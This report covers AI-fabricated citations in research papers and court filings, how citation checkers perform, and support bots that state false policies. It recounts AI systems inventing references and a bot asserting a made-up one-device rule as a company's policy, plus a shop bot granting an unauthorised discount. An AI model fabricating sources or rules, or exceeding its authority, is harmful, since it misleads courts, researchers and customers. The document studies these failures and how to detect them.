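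Fabricated references are also spread across many papers, usually a few in each, rather than concentrated in the work of a few reckless authors. On arXiv, the share of papers with a few unmatched references, up to 10% of the list, rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. The other collections show the same pattern, though on SSRN the share of papers with mostly unmatched references also rose noticeably, by 2 points. An affected list typically has one or two false references and is otherwise sound, so checking only a handful of entries will often miss them. Small teams and authors with few earlier publications were more likely to include fabricated references.

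Existing controls removed only a small part of the fabricated references. arXiv's moderators screen submissions but do not systematically check references. The manuscripts they rejected had a hallucination rate about 4.5 times that of accepted ones, but an estimated 78.8% of the non-existent references still passed moderation. Zhao and colleagues also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in journals, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. If some of these were real works missing from the catalogues, editors were right to keep them, and the true survival rate of fakes could be somewhat lower.

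### What an excess can and cannot identify

Suppose that 50 of every 10,000 references in some collection were unmatched before 2023, and 90 were in 2025. The excess of 40, or 0.4% of references, is a reasonable estimate of how many are fabricated, but it does not show which ones. About 50 of the 90 are still ordinary failures to match, so an editor who picked one at random and accused the author of fabricating it would be wrong more than half the time.

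The estimate also assumes that ordinary failures stay at 50. If authors began to cite more very recent preprints or obscure websites after 2022, or if the catalogues became slower to add new papers, the excess would include some genuine works. Zhao and colleagues have some evidence that these changes are not the main explanation. Within arXiv, fields and individual papers whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing also have more hallucinated references. The correlation across fields is moderate (0.44), so it supports their interpretation but does not settle it.

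Other features of the method lower the estimate. It checks only titles, so it misses real works cited with false authors. It also accepts a title if several papers in Google Scholar already cite it, so a fake counts as real once enough authors have copied it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that exist only because somebody cited them.

Counting unmatched references can greatly overstate fabrication, as one team found when it checked its own work. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be found, and treated them as evidence of widespread fabrication. For the new version, the team checked the suspicious entries by hand against the original bibliographies. Most were real works that the software had extracted badly from PDF files, and none were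 fabricated. A fresh search found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%, and 11 of them were in two papers. Nine of the 13 were in papers from which the original software had extracted no citations.

Zhao and colleagues avoid much of this problem by using a baseline, because extraction errors in 2021 and 2025 largely cancel out. Those errors don't cancel out in a study that reports a raw unmatched rate.

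### Checking each suspect

Other researchers have tried to confirm individual fakes. In the largest such audit, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, Topaz and colleagues examined 2.5 million biomedical papers published in PubMed Central between January 2023 and February 2026. They checked the 97.1 million references that had an identifying number, such as a DOI (a permanent code for a publication). They called a reference fabricated if the number led to a different work and they could not find the cited title in the major databases, and they also checked results by hand. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares this audit with Zhao and colleagues' study.

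Researchers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026, a tenfold increase in about three years.

The two audits agree on the direction, but their figures for the same collection are far apart. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample from PubMed Central average 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means about one hallucinated reference for every seven papers. Topaz and colleagues found that only one paper in 458 had any that year. Part of the gap must come from what they could check. Topaz and colleagues' audit excluded references without an identifying number, and an agent that invents an article may not invent a DOI for it. They also needed evidence against each reference, while Zhao and colleagues needed only a rise in the total.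 One in 277 is therefore best understood as a minimum, and the higher figure as an estimate that could include some genuine works. Neither audit can establish that a language model wrote a particular false reference, and Badalova and Mayr report that Topaz and colleagues also consider "paper mills", businesses that sell fake research, as a possible cause.

GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, scanned the 4,841 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Its staff confirmed 100 hallucinated citations by hand, in 53 of the papers. That is about one paper in 91, roughly three times the rate that Topaz and colleagues found in early 2026, although the methods differ too much for a firm comparison. Neralla and colleagues, who describe the audit, note that three to five expert reviewers had approved each of the 53 papers. Reviewers have seen most of the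 titles in a NeurIPS paper's reference list before, or feel they have, and the fakes often had titles very close to real ones.

Language technology conferences show a similar rise. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, analysed every paper from three of these conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with at least one hallucinated reference. Half of those papers came from EMNLP 2025, the latest conference in the study. The numbers are smaller in computing education. *Testing Our Foundations* confirmed 3 false references in the 2025 proceedings of the main American conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. Across all the conferences and journals it covered, a first screening produced 464 candidates, but a cautious manual check confirmed only 30. Some of the rejected candidates may also have been fabricated, but the check could not prove it.

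### *Mata v. Avianca*

In the best-known court case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued the Colombian airline over an injury. The airline asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the claim, and the passenger's lawyers needed precedents to oppose the dismissal. Their firm's subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, so one of them used ChatGPT. The brief they filed cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, complete with quotations.

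Avianca's lawyers could not find the cases. When the court asked for copies, the passenger's lawyers supplied decisions that ChatGPT had also written, which cited more non-existent cases. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. "A fake opinion is not 'existing law'," he wrote in a passage that Hicks quotes. Charlotin stresses in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the judge found they had acted in bad faith and punished them mainly for defending the fakes after others had questioned them.

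The judge attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his ruling as a warning. According to UNC Law Library, both of the main American legal databases at first included its full text and added links to the citations inside it, some of which led to other fake cases. Within days they replaced the text with an image. A search for the first party's name would also have turned up a promising result, because there is a real case called *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings*, which has nothing to do with airlines.

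Courts in Brazil and Australia had dealt with material that came, or appeared to come, from ChatGPT a month or two before *Mata*. But *Mata*'s fame left later lawyers with much less excuse for filing fabricated citations.

### More than two thousand decisions

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis at HEC Paris, began collecting such cases in April 2025 after noticing how little data there was. His database includes decisions in which the court found or implied that a party relied on material that an AI had made up. This is usually a fake citation, but it can also be a false quotation or another kind of argument. An accusation from the other side is not enough, although Charlotin uses his own judgement to include some cases in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed.

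The database has grown quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported a total of 712 decisions in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, recorded 2,184 on 10 October 2026. The total had reached 2,334 by 23 November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

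People without a lawyer file most of these papers. Of the 1,492 American entries in October, Vaquill counted 885 (59%) from people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involving lawyers. The difference is larger in Britain, where Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally attributes 64 of 100 entries to people representing themselves and 18 to lawyers, with the other 18 mixed or unclear. Lee's collection also includes suspected and disputed cases.

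In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn analysed 114 American cases up to October 2025 and found that half of the 129 law firms involved were solo practices and another 40% had no more than 25 lawyers. These figures don't show how much riskier small firms are, because that also depends on their share of all court filings. Lawyers at small firms may have fewer colleagues to check a brief and may use cheaper research tools, or they may file most of the papers in the kinds of case where these errors occur. The sample also includes large firms, and in April 2026 *The New York Times* reported AI errors in a filing by Sullivan & Cromwell.

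The number of new cases has recently begun to fall. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, and says there are not that many cases, all things considered. This could be right, but the most recent months are always likely to look low because decisions are still reaching the database. The errors may also be changing. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, cites a federal appeals court's observation in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law. These take a judge longer to find than a nonexistent case, so filings may not have improved as much as the fall in recorded cases suggests.

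### Why there is no failure rate for court filings

The failure rate is the share of filings prepared with AI, by lawyers and others, that are faulty. The database records only some of the faulty filings, and nobody knows how many filings were prepared with AI. The detected rate would be 2.3% if the 2,334 decisions came from 100,000 AI-assisted filings, but about 0.02% if they came from 10 million.

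A case is also recorded only if the other side or the judge notices the error, the court mentions it in a decision, and Charlotin finds that decision. The last step is easier in the United States, where court records are relatively accessible. Even counts of detected American cases differ. At the start of June 2026 Charlotin had recorded 1,058. A few days later, the legal database Lexis had attached its warning about suspected AI citations to 889 cases, and Westlaw had attached its own to 797.

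Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park made the most direct attempt to measure how common fabricated citations are. Their abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). They examined millions of court filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no spike in invalid citations. About 6% of citations were defective every year, including the years before ChatGPT was released.

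This corrects the impression that the court cases give, but it does not mean that fabricated citations are harmless or absent. With 6% of citations already defective, one AI fabrication in every thousand citations would raise the rate only to 6.1%, which is easy to miss. Zhao and colleagues could detect such small changes in scientific papers because their matching left far fewer references unexplained. The filings also end in 2025, and more than half of the decisions in Charlotin's database came after that.

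The two sorts of error are not equally serious. A lawyer who mistypes a page number usually still leaves enough for a reader to find the case, and Sobel, Liu and Park call a citation "referentially valid" if it effectively leads to an existing authority. Nobody can find *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, because the case does not exist. But a mistyped citation and an invented one can look exactly alike on the page, and Sobel, Liu and Park argue that courts should judge them by the same standard, whether a person or a program made the mistake.

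## Checking citations against records

Looking up a citation can often show whether it was mistyped or invented, because only a mistyped one leads to a real work. Programs now do this for whole reference lists. They catch most false references, but they also flag many sound ones, so people have to check every flag.

### One reference, step by step

Suppose a paper cites Dana Whitlock's "Baggage Claims at Sea", the invented article from the previous section, but gives the year as 2011 instead of 2016. The checker receives the paper as a PDF, which stores characters and their positions on the page but doesn't label titles or authors. The checker must first find the reference list and split it into entries, some of which continue in the next column or on the next page.

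The checker then splits the entry into author, title, journal and year fields. In *Source or It Didn't Happen*, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) compared ways of doing this for their checker, CiteTracer. A parser with fixed rules got the authors right 85.6% of the time, and having a language model reread the text raised this to 98.2%. Mistakes at this stage affect the later checks. CiteTracer wrongly flagged 34 of 1,023 sound references as hallucinated when it received them in BibTeX, a text format with labelled fields, and 69 of 1,015 when it read them from a PDF.

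The program bibtex-updater, which Kim and colleagues developed, then searches several catalogues by title and first author. It scores each record, giving 70% of the weight to title similarity and 30% to author overlap, and keeps the one with the highest score. Whitlock's real article would score 100%. If the paper had instead cited "Lost Luggage and Carrier Liability", which Whitlock never wrote, the best record might still be "Baggage Claims at Sea". With a title similarity of, say, 40%, it would score 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 100 = 58%, and more than half of that would come from the author's name.

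The program then compares the fields one by one and finds that the years differ. It has to ignore harmless differences, such as initials or abbreviated journal names, which is difficult. The tested version of bibtex-updater had a list of alternative names for 17 major machine learning conferences and journals, but it often failed to recognise abbreviations such as "Proc. Natl. Acad. Sci. U.S.A.", which caused many false alarms.

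The verdict for the Whitlock reference is "year mismatch", so an editor knows that the article exists and that the year needs correcting. CiteTracer also has a middle category, between valid and hallucinated, for three kinds of reference: those that use nicknames ("Kate" for "Katherine"), those to blog posts and code repositories that scholarly catalogues don't cover, and those with minor details that no catalogue records. When Li and colleagues used GPT-5.5 for the whole check, it labelled 174 of 271 references from this category as hallucinated.

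A search can also fail for technical reasons. During Kim and colleagues' tests, the Semantic Scholar catalogue rejected their access key, and OpenAlex, another catalogue, began requiring a key in early 2026. A checker that treats a failed request as "no record found" can flag a real citation as fabricated.

Recent papers are especially hard to check because catalogues take time to add them, and a model that checks references from memory did not encounter them in training. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of sound references to papers from 2021 to 2023, and 75.9% of those to papers from 2024 and 2025. Kim and colleagues also gave eleven models real biomedical papers from 2026, and every model flagged at least 94% of them. In 89% of these false alarms, the stated reason was that the date lay in the future.

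### HALLMARK

Kim and colleagues first published their HALLMARK test in July 2026 and later revised it. It has 2,526 entries, of which 1,036 are sound references, mostly to papers from five machine-learning conferences. The researchers made most of the false ones by altering real references. Language models wrote some, and 108 came from published papers. There are 14 types of error, grouped by how much work a person needs to do to find them:

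- **Easy:** a DOI that leads nowhere, an invented conference or journal, placeholder authors such as "John Doe", or a year in the future.
- **Medium:** a fake title with real authors, the wrong conference or journal, the wrong authors, a preprint cited as a published paper, invented details with a real DOI, details merged from several papers, or a shortened author list that looks complete.
- **Hard:** a title that is wrong by a word or two, an entirely invented but realistic work, or a preprint with both the wrong venue and the wrong year.

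Thirteen of the tools were independent of the test: a simple DOI lookup and twelve language models that judged each reference from memory. The researchers also tested their own program, models with access to lookups, and a two-stage check in which bibtex-updater sends only uncertain references to a model. The table gives results for the main public set of 1,119 entries, 606 of them false. The last column gives the calculated precision for a collection in which 2% of references are false.

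| Check | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 alone | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with catalogue lookups | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 alone | 91.1% | 70.2% | 3% |
| Two-stage check with Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% |

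The DOI lookup rarely flags a real reference, but it misses nearly four in five false ones, because many have no DOI or have one that works. The models often miss small changes to real references. GPT-5.1 on its own caught every reference with an invented venue, but only 44.8% of those with the wrong authors and 57.7% of those with a slightly wrong title. A rough memory of a paper's title is not enough to catch these changes. Bibtex-updater, which checks references against a catalogue, caught 98.5% of those with the wrong authors and 88.5% of those with a slightly wrong title.

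### Why lookups raised false alarms

One might expect access to catalogues to reduce false alarms, but GPT-5.1's rate rose from 41.1% to 47.8%. The change was much larger for Sonnet 4.6, from 12.7% to 43.1%, when the researchers let it use bibtex-updater as a tool. (The 12.7% comes from a run in May. The same model had a rate of 16.1% in September, so these figures can shift even when the model's name stays the same.)

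Kim and colleagues found that the models tended to flag a reference as soon as one catalogue had no match. They then applied three fixed rules to the same search results from three catalogues, without a language model:

| Rule | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if any catalogue lacks the title | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Flag if most catalogues lack it | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| Flag only if all three lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% |

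The strictest rule avoids most false alarms, but it misses references that have a real title but wrong details. Bibtex-updater therefore also looks for contradictions, such as a record with the same title but different authors. It caught 82.0% of false references, with a false-positive rate of 5.1%.

Lookups do less harm when the catalogues cover the literature well. Kim and colleagues also tested 341 references that ChatGPT had written for an earlier study, each already checked by hand. The real ones were journal articles, easy to find in catalogues. GPT-5.1 with bibtex-updater caught 97.5% of the false references and wrongly flagged only 4.5% of the real ones.

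### How far to trust the two-stage result

In the two-stage check, bibtex-updater settled 882 of the 1,119 references and passed the other 237 to Sonnet 4.6, which could make up to five lookups for each. Sonnet classified 151 as false and 2 as sound, and the researchers counted the 84 it left undecided as flagged. Flagging all 237 without consulting Sonnet would have added only two flags, so the model made very little difference to the headline result.

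Kim and colleagues call the result an upper bound because they developed bibtex-updater alongside the test, and the error types partly match the program's checks. The choice of sound references probably improves the result too. Nearly all of them had to appear in at least two catalogues, so the test has few of the obscure but real works that cause trouble in practice.

The false-positive rate rose to 5.8% on a second set of references and to 18.9% on biomedical papers from 2021 to 2023. In the biomedical test, bibtex-updater returned a verdict on only 29% of the sound references, so the rest went to Sonnet. Sonnet is much more useful here, but the false-positive rate is slightly higher than that of Sonnet alone in the main test.

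The ranking also depends on what counts as a hallucination. About a quarter of the false references in HALLMARK describe a real work with a wrong venue, year or publication status, or an incomplete author list. A copy editor would want to know about these mistakes, but a conference looking for fraud might not. If flagging them counts as a false accusation, bibtex-updater alone ranks above the two-stage check.

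### What a flag is worth

Suppose a conference checks 10,000 references and 200 of them (2%) are false. Sonnet 4.6 alone would flag about 183 of the false references (91.6%) and about 1,578 of the 9,800 sound ones (16.1%), so about 10% of its flags would be correct. The two-stage check would flag 198 false references and 363 sound ones, so about 35% of its flags would be correct.

Even 2% may overestimate the rate of false references. Zhao and colleagues estimated a rate of 0.39% for arXiv, and Kim and colleagues found a rate they could not distinguish from zero in the real submissions they examined.

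| False references in 10,000 | Check | False ones flagged | Sound ones flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Sonnet 4.6 alone | 183 | 1,578 | 10.4% |
| 200 | Two-stage | 198 | 363 | 35.3% |
| 39 | Sonnet 4.6 alone | 36 | 1,604 | 2.2% |
| 39 | Two-stage | 39 | 369 | 9.5% |

A false alarm is more likely for a whole paper than for a single reference. If a paper has 50 sound references and the two-stage check wrongly flags each with a probability of 3.7%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.963⁵⁰, or about 85%. (This assumes independent errors, which is only roughly true.) A conference that rejected every flagged paper would therefore reject most papers by honest authors.

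The same check is far more useful to someone reviewing their own work. A lawyer with 30 citations in a brief might get five false alarms from a checker as cautious as Sonnet, but looking up five cases is worth it to avoid a sanction. Kim and colleagues likewise recommend a high detection rate when a miss would have serious consequences and somebody has time to review the flags.

Letting a model answer "uncertain" may also help. In a trial with 150 references, a prompt that encouraged Sonnet 4.6 to do so cut its false-positive rate from 12.1% to 1.5%, but its detection rate also fell, from 90.9% to 66.7%. Only 69 references were sound, so 1.5% is a single false alarm and the true rate could easily be higher.

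### References as authors write them

Clean test data can hide a citation checker's false alarms. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) built two test sets. The first contains 3,586 official catalogue records and 2,500 altered versions. The second contains 2,889 real and 467 false references collected from manuscripts and other scholarly sources. The table compares four existing checkers with the researchers' own system, which searches the web and then, if necessary, scholarly catalogues.

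| Checker | False-positive rate, clean records | False-positive rate, real-world set | Detection rate, real-world set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 47.7% | 78.4% |
| GPTZero | 17.4% | 47.0% | 72.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.2% | 14.3% | 75.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.8% | 26.2% | 74.7% |
| CiteAudit's own system | 3.8% | 5.2% | 95.1% |

GPT-5.2 flagged no real references with the clean records but almost half of them in the second set. Sonnet 4.5's false-positive rate was instead lower in the second set, for no obvious reason. Shi and colleagues argue that the two sets are closely comparable because GPTZero caught the same share of false references in both. But the false-positive rates show that the real references are not comparable, even if the false ones may be. Shi and colleagues also found that general chatbots did not reliably search when told to, which could explain some of the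 erratic results.

The test's designers also developed the system that did best on it. That system's results on the second set would give a precision of about 27% at a base rate of 2%, in the same range as the two-stage check.

Badalova and Mayr, of the German social science institute GESIS, ran a small independent comparison of five free tools. They tested the tools on 104 references from three documents, having first established by hand that 71 were sound and 33 had problems.

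| Tool | Problems found (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

HalluCiteChecker, the most cautious tool, still flagged 28% of the sound references and missed nearly half of the problems. The test can't support a firm ranking, because it used only three documents and one of them supplied 26 of the 33 problems. HalRef may also have been at a disadvantage, because it is designed for PDFs in the format of one family of conferences. But all five tools had false-positive rates far above the 3.7% in HALLMARK, which Badalova and Mayr attribute to poor extraction from PDFs, gaps in the catalogues and limits on access to them.

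### Screening at conferences

Machine-learning conferences have used such checks to reject papers. ICLR (2025) announced that authors had to disclose their use of language models and were responsible for the output. Esau, Shmatko and colleagues then scanned 300 submissions with their company's tool and reported, in *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*, that three to five reviewers had missed each false reference they found.

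In a retrospective on its 2026 conference, ICLR (2026) describes how it screened the references in its 19,525 submissions. A program extracted the references and checked them against several catalogues and a web search. The program had a "significant false positive rate" and would, for example, flag a real foreign paper because the authors had translated its title into English. Area chairs, who oversee the reviews of a group of papers, looked at the flags, and the programme chairs then checked every flagged reference. The conference rejected a flagged paper only after at least three people had reviewed it, and authors could appeal.

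Li and colleagues later collected 807 false references from 647 of the rejected submissions. CiteTracer flagged 796 of them and put the other 11 in its middle category. This is a good result, but the set contains no sound references, so it can't show how often CiteTracer flags those by mistake. It also leaves out any fakes that ICLR's own screening missed, which may be harder to find.

ACL, the main conference on language technology, checked papers for its 2026 meeting after accepting them. An automated system flagged possible problems. Senior organisers then confirmed that the cited works did not exist and rejected more than 100 papers. The conference later required these papers to go through the normal resubmission process.

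Conferences disagree on which citation errors deserve rejection. According to Kim and colleagues, ICML counts a reference as hallucinated only if no document with a similar title exists, so wrong venues and swapped author lists don't count. ICLR also counts references with "egregiously incorrect" details. ACL's rules mention hallucinated references without defining them. An author who cites a real paper with the wrong authors could therefore have a paper rejected at one conference but not at another.

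### Court records

Legal citations are easier to look up than scholarly references because the volume, series and page number show where to find the case. A checker looks there and compares the name of the case with the name in the brief. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) mentions a filing that would fail this comparison because it cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a database number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*.

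Hicks reports that by November 2026, Free Law Project offered its lookup service for developers, a way for anyone to check a single citation on its website, and a connector that let AI assistants search the court records while they worked. The connector may prevent a fabricated citation instead of catching it later. Citators, which track overturned cases, were still paid services, though Free Law Project was building a free one.

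Liu and colleagues at Princeton tested whether an agent could do more of the checking. They took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs written between 2012 and 2021 and inserted errors into half of them. They also added 300 short statements that language models had written about what a court decided. Of the 4,499 citations, 1,107 were faulty. The agent could search legal databases and the web. When it ran on GPT-5, it took an average of 15.3 steps to check an excerpt.

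It caught 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with precision, was only 55.0%. That implies a precision of about 41%, so more than half of its flags were wrong, even though about a quarter of the citations were faulty. Errors would be much rarer in court filings, so there would probably be far more false alarms for each one. A few of the apparent false alarms were correct because the original briefs contained their own mistakes, such as a volume number given as 216 instead of 276.

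The agent did best on errors that a lookup could reveal. In a shorter account with slightly different figures, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson report that it caught every non-existent citation and 97.1% of the mismatched names. But the researchers created the non-existent citations by inserting implausible volume or page numbers, and citations that a model invents may be more convincing.

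The agent caught only 52.8% of wrong page references within a case. Free databases often lack the official page numbers, so a better model would not solve this. Liu and colleagues want courts to publish complete official versions of their decisions and to consider screening documents when people file them. This would especially help people without a lawyer, who usually can't afford the commercial databases. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, but it does not allow automated agents to search it.

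### Whether the source supports the claim

A brief could say that ferry companies pay most claims and cite Whitlock's article, where the figure is 40%. If the reference itself were correct, it would pass all of these checks. To find the error, a checker has to get the full text, find the figure, and compare it with the brief. The abstract may not give the figure, and many articles are behind a paywall.

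Liu and colleagues provide one of the best recent measurements of this harder check. GPT-5 with search caught 95.2% of the quotations in which the researchers had replaced a word or two with synonyms, and 83.2% of the cases in which a brief or statement misrepresented what a court had decided. The second figure may overstate how well it detects misrepresentations, because many of them came from 300 statements written by language models. Of those statements, 258 were wrong, so an agent that flagged all 300 would have caught every error among them.

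It can also be hard to decide what the right answer is. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight models on 624 pairs of a claim and a source. One claim describes a Taylor series, a way of approximating a mathematical function, as a finite sum and cites a textbook that defines it as an infinite one. The link works and the book is on the right subject, but it contradicts the claim. Six language models supplied the reference answers. They disagreed 115 times about whether a source supported a claim and 263 times about whether it was relevant, often because the source was on the right topic but contradicted the claim. A high score therefore means agreement with other models, which may make the same mistakes.

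*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) treats any single checker's verdict as uncertain and uses trusted answers to estimate how much error remains.

Support is also a matter of degree. *NLPCC 2026 Task 10* (2026) describes a competition in which systems must distinguish direct support from overstatement, sources that are only on the same topic, and irrelevant sources. If a brief said that all transport companies pay 40% of luggage claims, Whitlock's article would support part of that statement, but the correct verdict would be overstatement. The systems must also identify the paragraphs behind their verdict. This is useful even when the verdict is wrong, because a lawyer can read one paragraph about ferry claims much faster than the whole article.

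## Invented policies and how support agents are held to the real ones

A support agent usually states a rule in its company's name without citing a source, so a checker has no reference to look up. Customers have little reason to doubt the answer because they assume that a company knows its own rules.

### One device per subscription

In April 2025, some programmers using Cursor, a code editor made by Anysphere, found that it logged them out whenever they switched computers. One of them asked customer support about it and received an email signed "Sam", which said Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to eWeek, which took the wording from a Reddit post that has since disappeared. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the reply called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy.

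Cursor had no such policy, and Sam was a bot. Several customers received the false rule, according to a *New York Times* extract in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039*. The story spread quickly on Reddit and Hacker News, and users reported cancelling their subscriptions. Neither Goldman nor eWeek reports how many cancelled.

Michael Truell, a co-founder, answered on Reddit that customers were free to use Cursor on several machines and that the email was an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". He apologised and said the company was investigating a bug that logged users out. eWeek later reported his explanation that a security update had caused the logouts. The company fixed the problem, refunded the affected users and began labelling AI-written support replies.

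The accounts don't identify the documents the bot could search, so how it arrived at the rule is partly a matter of inference. But three things made an invented rule likely. First, the customer asked why the program logged them out, and an answer to that question normally includes a reason, just as a citation normally includes a page number, even when the model has none to give. Second, no document could have supplied the real reason, because the company had not yet found the fault. Third, a limit of one device per subscription would explain exactly what the customer saw, and many software licences have such a limit, so a model was likely to write it.

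An invented rule that fits what customers see is unusually hard for them to disprove. A Cursor user who tested Sam's rule by opening a second laptop would be logged out again, which would seem to confirm it, whereas anyone who looks up an invented court case finds nothing. The rule could also delay the repair, because customers who believe a fault is a security feature have no reason to report it. If Sam had passed the question to a person, the company would have had an early bug report and avoided the scandal.

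### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known legal case about a support bot's false statement predates the Cursor incident and may not involve a language model. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued".

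The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to a page on the same website, where the airline stated that the policy did not apply once travel was complete. Moffatt booked both flights at full price and applied for the reduction on 17 November. In February 2023, after weeks of emails, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chat. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and pointed to the link. The employee said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot, but the airline still did not pay.

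Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, called this "a remarkable submission" because the argument in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

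Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, found negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. The dispute was mainly about negligence and reliance. Air Canada said the correct information was on another page, but did not explain why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of the website against another. Rivers also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

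The airline had to pay CA$812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement rate. (They should have been $20 higher. Two of the sums in the decision are each wrong by $10, both in the airline's favour.)

The decision does not establish that the chatbot hallucinated, although people often cite the case as an early AI hallucination. In Goldman's article, for example, the head of a security company describes an AI chatbot that told customers about a refund policy that didn't exist. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, and Rivers defined the term broadly enough to cover any automated system that responds to a user's input. The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An employee may well have written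 the answer in advance, in which case the software invented nothing and the airline had published two contradictory rules. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the decision as a small step from earlier law on people's liability for their pre-programmed tools.

The ruling's authority is also limited. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, wrote to other legal scholars that the ruling was low-level and analysed the problem "rather superficially". The airline sent an employee, not a lawyer, and relied on its tariff terms without giving the tribunal a copy. A company with a better-prepared defence might do better elsewhere.

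### Holding a company to its bot's words

Moffatt got compensation for a loss, but a stricter rule would hold a company to the promise itself. Under the doctrine of *apparent authority*, a business is bound by a representative's promise if the business made it reasonable to believe that the representative had the authority to make that promise. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, in the Syracuse Journal of Science & Technology Law, discusses whether this doctrine should apply to bots. It describes a shop whose support bot negotiated with a customer until the discount reached 80%, then generated a coupon code. The bot had no authority to give discounts, and the shop's order system rejected the code. The customer paid a deposit on a large order anyway and wrote the code in the comments. The owner refunded the deposit, cancelled the order and explained that the code was invalid.

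There is a good case for making the company pay for its bot's false answers. The company chose the bot, controls the documents it uses and can test it before customers see it, while customers can do none of this. If customers bear the cost of false answers and the company keeps the savings on wages, the company also has little reason to pay for a checker.

A human clerk who grants an 80% discount usually does it once, while a bot can make the same promise to thousands of people before anyone notices. Customers can also try different phrasings until a bot agrees. Requiring that a customer's reliance on the promise be reasonable deals with much of this problem. A grieving passenger who reads a plausible refund procedure on an airline's website has a strong claim. The claim is weak if a customer haggles a bot down to a fifth of the price and then sees the system reject the code. Cases between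 these are harder, such as when a bot offers an unusually generous discount unprompted.

Whichever rule the courts adopt, it would do little about a case like Cursor's. Holding a company to its bot's words helps customers when the bot is too generous, but Sam's rule took away something customers were entitled to, so nobody would want to enforce it. A user who bought a second subscription because of the email could claim the price back, but one who stopped using a second computer would have trouble proving any loss. Invented restrictions may therefore cost a company little in court, even if they annoy many customers.

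Warnings are another partial answer. Business Law Today advises companies to tell consumers about the limitations of their AI tools, and Cursor's labels at least make clear that Sam isn't a person. But a label on a reply about devices doesn't help the customer find out whether the rule is real. It could also make relying on the reply look less reasonable, which would shift the cost of errors to customers without making errors less common.

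### Breaking a rule and making one up

Most research on support agents concerns agents that break real rules, such as when an agent cancels a ticket that the airline's policy says customers cannot cancel. Sam invented a rule instead of breaking one. A checker can detect a broken rule by comparing the action with the few rules that govern it, but it has to search the whole policy to establish that a rule was invented.

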